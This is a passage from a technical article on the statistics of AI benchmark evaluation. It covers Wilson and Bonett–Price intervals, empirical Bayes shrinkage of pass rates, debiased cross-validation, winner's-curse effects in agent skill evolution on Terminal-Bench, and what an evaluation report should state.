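Arawjo simulated samples of up to 100 questions with true pass rates from 2% to 98%. Wilson intervals contained the true rate 95.3% of the time on average and at least 90.8% of the time in every setting. Intervals made by resampling the questions contained it 82.5% of the time on average and 16.6% in the worst setting. A model with a 2% pass rate usually fails every question in a sample of 15, and resampling those failures produces only failures, so the interval contains only 0% and misses the true rate. On samples from real benchmarks,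 where extreme pass rates were less common, Wilson intervals contained the true rate 95.8% of the time on average, and resampling intervals 91.0%.

The table compares the 95% intervals for the category with 4 correct answers out of 10.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate, usual formula | 0.40 | 0.10–0.70 |
| Raw rate, Wilson | 0.40 | 0.17–0.69 |
| Simple posterior, strength 68 | 0.62 | 0.51–0.72 |
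| Average over five strengths | 0.60 | 0.38–0.72 |
| James-Stein with Morris's correction | 0.56 | 0.28–0.83 |

Evalstats would report nothing here because it gives no statistics for fewer than 15 questions, a sensible default for a tool that can't borrow information from other categories. The Wilson interval also assumes independent questions, so it doesn't apply to 50 results from five attempts at each of ten tasks if the aim is to generalise to other tasks. Evalstats has methods for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves their validation to later work.

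### Testing estimates on held-out attempts

An evaluator can check whether shrinkage helped on a particular run by predicting attempts that the model wasn't fitted to, much as Efron and Morris predicted the rest of the season:

1. Split each task's attempts at random into two parts.
2. Fit the prior and compute the shrunken rates from the first part.
3. Average the squared distance between each estimate and the task's raw rate in the second part.
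4. Subtract the luck in those held-out rates.
5. Do the same for the raw rates from the first part and for their plain mean.

For a held-out rate h from n attempts, the luck to subtract is h(1 − h)/(n − 1), which has the right average when n is at least two. Suppose true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with five attempts in each part. The expected scores are:

| Estimate | Before subtracting | After subtracting |
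|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Shrunken rate | 0.057 | 0.024 |
| Plain mean | 0.117 | 0.083 |

The correction doesn't change the ranking of the methods, since it subtracts the same amount from each score. Without it, shrinkage appears to reduce the error by 14%, when the true reduction is 29%. With one held-out attempt per task, the evaluator can't estimate how much luck adds to the scores, but can still compare the methods by the differences between their scores.

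Comparing the shrunken rates with the plain mean is as important as comparing them with the raw rates. If the mean does as well as the shrunken rates, as happened with Brown's nonpitchers, the run contains little usable information about individual tasks.

The test measures the accuracy of estimates made from only part of the attempts. The final estimates use all of them, so they will be more accurate and shrinkage will improve them by less. The held-out attempts must also be independent of the rest given the true rates, so it is better to hold out attempts from another day. To test predictions for tasks the run never reached, the evaluator must hold out whole tasks.

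### The debiased cross-validation score

Holding out half of a small sample wastes data. Cross-validation instead divides each category's questions into, say, five folds, fits the estimates five times with a different fold left out, and scores each fit against the fold it didn't use. When the folds come from one small sample, the held-out rates are noisy, which inflates the usual score for every set of estimates. The score also favours estimates that stay close to the sample, because if the sampled questions in a category happen to be too easy, they tend to be too easy in every fold.

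Kawano and colleagues correct for both. They first remove the noise from splitting the sample, using the variation between folds. Then they add

−d + 2 × covariance of the direct estimate and the candidate estimate

where d is the variance of the direct estimate. For the direct estimate itself, the covariance is d, so the score rises by d. For a Fay–Herriot estimate with own-data weight w, it is approximately wd, so the score changes by (2w − 1)d. An estimate that ignores the category's own data has a covariance near zero, and its score falls by d. The correction therefore penalises an estimate for following the luck of the sample.

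They tested the score on users' ratings of AI responses in PRISM, using samples of 10% of the responses and seven candidate estimates for 63 categories. They compared it with uncorrected cross-validation and with two designs that split the same budget into separate samples for fitting and checking. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions.

| Validation method | True error of the chosen estimate | Rank correlation with the true order | Reported error ÷ true error |
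|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased cross-validation | 1.54 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Uncorrected cross-validation | 1.53 | 0.88 | 4.00 |
| Split sample, 50/50 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 2.59 |
| Split sample, 80/20 | 1.68 | 0.62 | 3.54 |

The correction did not help in choosing an estimate, and uncorrected cross-validation did marginally better. The correction was useful for measuring the chosen estimate's error, shown in the last column. The other methods overstated that error by a factor of 2.6 to 4, so an evaluator using them might have discarded good estimates or paid for unnecessary ratings.

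Scores from a single sample can still be misleading, and the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. In the sample that Kawano and colleagues work through in detail, the score ranked all seven candidates correctly but put the best one's error at 1.09 rating points, when its typical error was 1.53.

### Differences between models

Shrinking several models' pass rates toward one mean, like using a uniform prior, preserves their order if every model has the same number of attempts, but can reverse it otherwise. The new order may be the best guess about which model is better, but readers will misunderstand it unless they can see how many attempts each model had.

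Shrinking two models toward one mean also shrinks the gap between them. If both have own-data weight w,

difference between estimates = w × difference between raw rates

Suppose model A passes 80% of tasks overall and 90% in one category, and model B passes 60% overall and 70% in that category. Shrinking both category rates toward a common mean of 70%, with a weight of 0.5, gives estimates of 80% and 70%. This cuts A's lead in the category from 20 points to 10, even though A also leads by 20 points overall. Shrinking each model's category rate toward its own overall average gives 85% and 65%, which keeps the lead at 20 points.

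Shrinking the differences themselves is often simpler. The evaluator computes model A's rate minus model B's in each category, then shrinks these differences toward their average, using their own variance. The raw overall difference needs no shrinkage.

Comparisons should also be paired by task when both models tried the same ones. Suppose that on 80 tasks tried once each, A alone passes 14, B alone passes 6, both pass 36 and neither passes 24. A's lead is 10 points. Evalstats uses the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one task to each of the two groups on which the models disagree:

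a = 15/82, b = 7/82

difference = a − b = 0.098

standard error = √( (a + b − (a − b)²)/82 ) = 0.056

The 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.21, so the result is suggestive but doesn't establish which model is better. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.078. In Arawjo's simulations, Bonett–Price coverage was at least 90% in every setting.

Comparing more models raises the chance of finding a false difference. For c comparisons, the Šidák correction gives each interval a confidence level of 0.95^(1/c). Five models make ten pairs, so each pair needs a 99.5% interval. Evalstats then puts models it can't separate in the same rank band.

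None of this helps if the grades are biased. Arawjo advises using a random sample of human grades to correct every comparison that relies on an AI judge, even when the judge and humans agree closely. For ratings on a five-point scale, tests on uncorrected judge scores gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect.

### The best of many is partly lucky

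Suppose 20 models each have a true pass rate of 0.6 on every one of 50 tasks and try each task once. Each score has a standard error of 0.07, and the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, or about 0.73.

Shrinkage corrects for this bias on average when the prior is right. A posterior mean already accounts for the observed score, so choosing the highest one introduces no further bias. With 20 equal models, the fitted weight on each model's own data would usually be close to zero, so the winner's estimate would fall back to about 0.6. New attempts by the winner are the best check, as they are for an exceptional task.

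In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) show how much a winning score can overstate improvement when it is partly due to luck. They studied agent evolution, in which software repeatedly proposes changes to an agent's written instructions and keeps those that score higher. They re-evaluated the instructions from 16 such runs on Terminal-Bench, using eight attempts per task where the original runs had used one. The scores recorded during evolution had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points, but on re-evaluation the changes were between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

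### Ranking agent skills with a beta prior

Zeng and colleagues also used empirical Bayes to examine whether there were better instructions for the software to find. A model wrote 100 skills, which are short documents of advice for an agent. An agent then attempted each of ten other Terminal-Bench tasks 16 times with each skill, making 16,000 attempts in total.

For each task, a beta prior was fitted to the 100 skills' results by the method of moments, with the prior strength capped at 100. The cap prevents the model from giving every skill the same estimate when their results vary no more than chance would predict. At the cap, a skill's own 16 attempts get a weight of 0.14 in its estimate.

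They estimated the true pass rate of the best of K randomly chosen skills by drawing 8,000 sets of plausible true rates from the posterior and averaging the best rate over all possible groups of K skills. They used this method because the highest raw rate would overstate the best skill's true rate, while the highest shrunken rate would understate it. With a two-hour limit per attempt, the estimate rose from 49.2% for one skill to 61.8% for the best of 100, with the best skill chosen separately for each task.

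Most of that rise would appear even if the skills were equally good. Zeng and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets per task in which every skill had the same true rate, and applied the same method to them. The simulated best of 100 reached 58.4%. Only the remaining 3.4 points of the apparent 12.5-point gain are therefore evidence that the skills differ.

That remainder grew with the cap, from 2.2 points at a cap of 30 to 4.8 at 300 and 6.4 with no cap. At a cap of 30, the ranges for the real and simulated data overlapped. The results support the claim that some skills are better than others on particular tasks, but they don't measure the advantage precisely.

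The evidence for one skill that helps on all ten tasks is weaker. The best skill overall passed 57.5% of its 160 attempts, 8.3 points above average, which Zeng and colleagues present as a real advantage. The standard error of such a score is probably 3 to 3.5 points. The best of 100 equally good skills would score about 2.5 standard errors above average, so luck alone could produce a lead of 7.5 to 9 points.

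Even where skills differ, a single attempt can't identify the better one. In a second set of 100 skills, choosing by one attempt picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. Averaging 16 attempts per candidate during evolution raised the mean final test score from 61.4% to 64.4%.

The same problem affects comparisons between evolution methods, because two runs of one method produce different instructions. If σ² is the variance from repeated evaluation and τ² the variance between runs of the method, detecting a true gap Δ with 80% power takes about

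2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + σ²) / Δ²

runs of each method. On Terminal-Bench, the median gap in nine published papers, 3.4 points, would require 23 runs. None of those papers' 178 main results included an error bar.

### What a report should state

Missing statistics are common elsewhere too. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any. According to a summary by Future Ethics, NIST's guide asks evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model, disclose its assumptions and use intervals that match the quantity they report. For a partial run with shrunken rates, a reader needs:

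- **The target.** Say whether the rates describe the benchmark's own tasks or a wider population, and which version of the model, scaffold and benchmark the run used.
- **The sample.** Give the number of tasks and attempts planned and completed, how chance decided which ones to run, the stopping rule, and the treatment of timeouts and crashes.
- **The raw results.** List passes and attempts for every task or category next to its shrunken rate. Use the task-weighted raw mean for the overall score.
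- **The prior.** Give its mean, strength and shape, the number of units it was fitted to, and any groups or predictors. Show each unit's own-data weight.
- **The intervals.** Name the method, say whether it allows for uncertainty in the prior, and say whether its coverage is an average over units. Add a Wilson interval for any category that matters on its own.
- **The validation.** Report the held-out error of the shrunken rates, the raw rates and the plain mean.
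- **The comparisons.** Give intervals for paired differences and the number of models, prompts or skills tried, including those that were dropped. Report fresh attempts for the winner. For a method that produces a new agent each time, report the variance between runs separately from the variance between evaluations.
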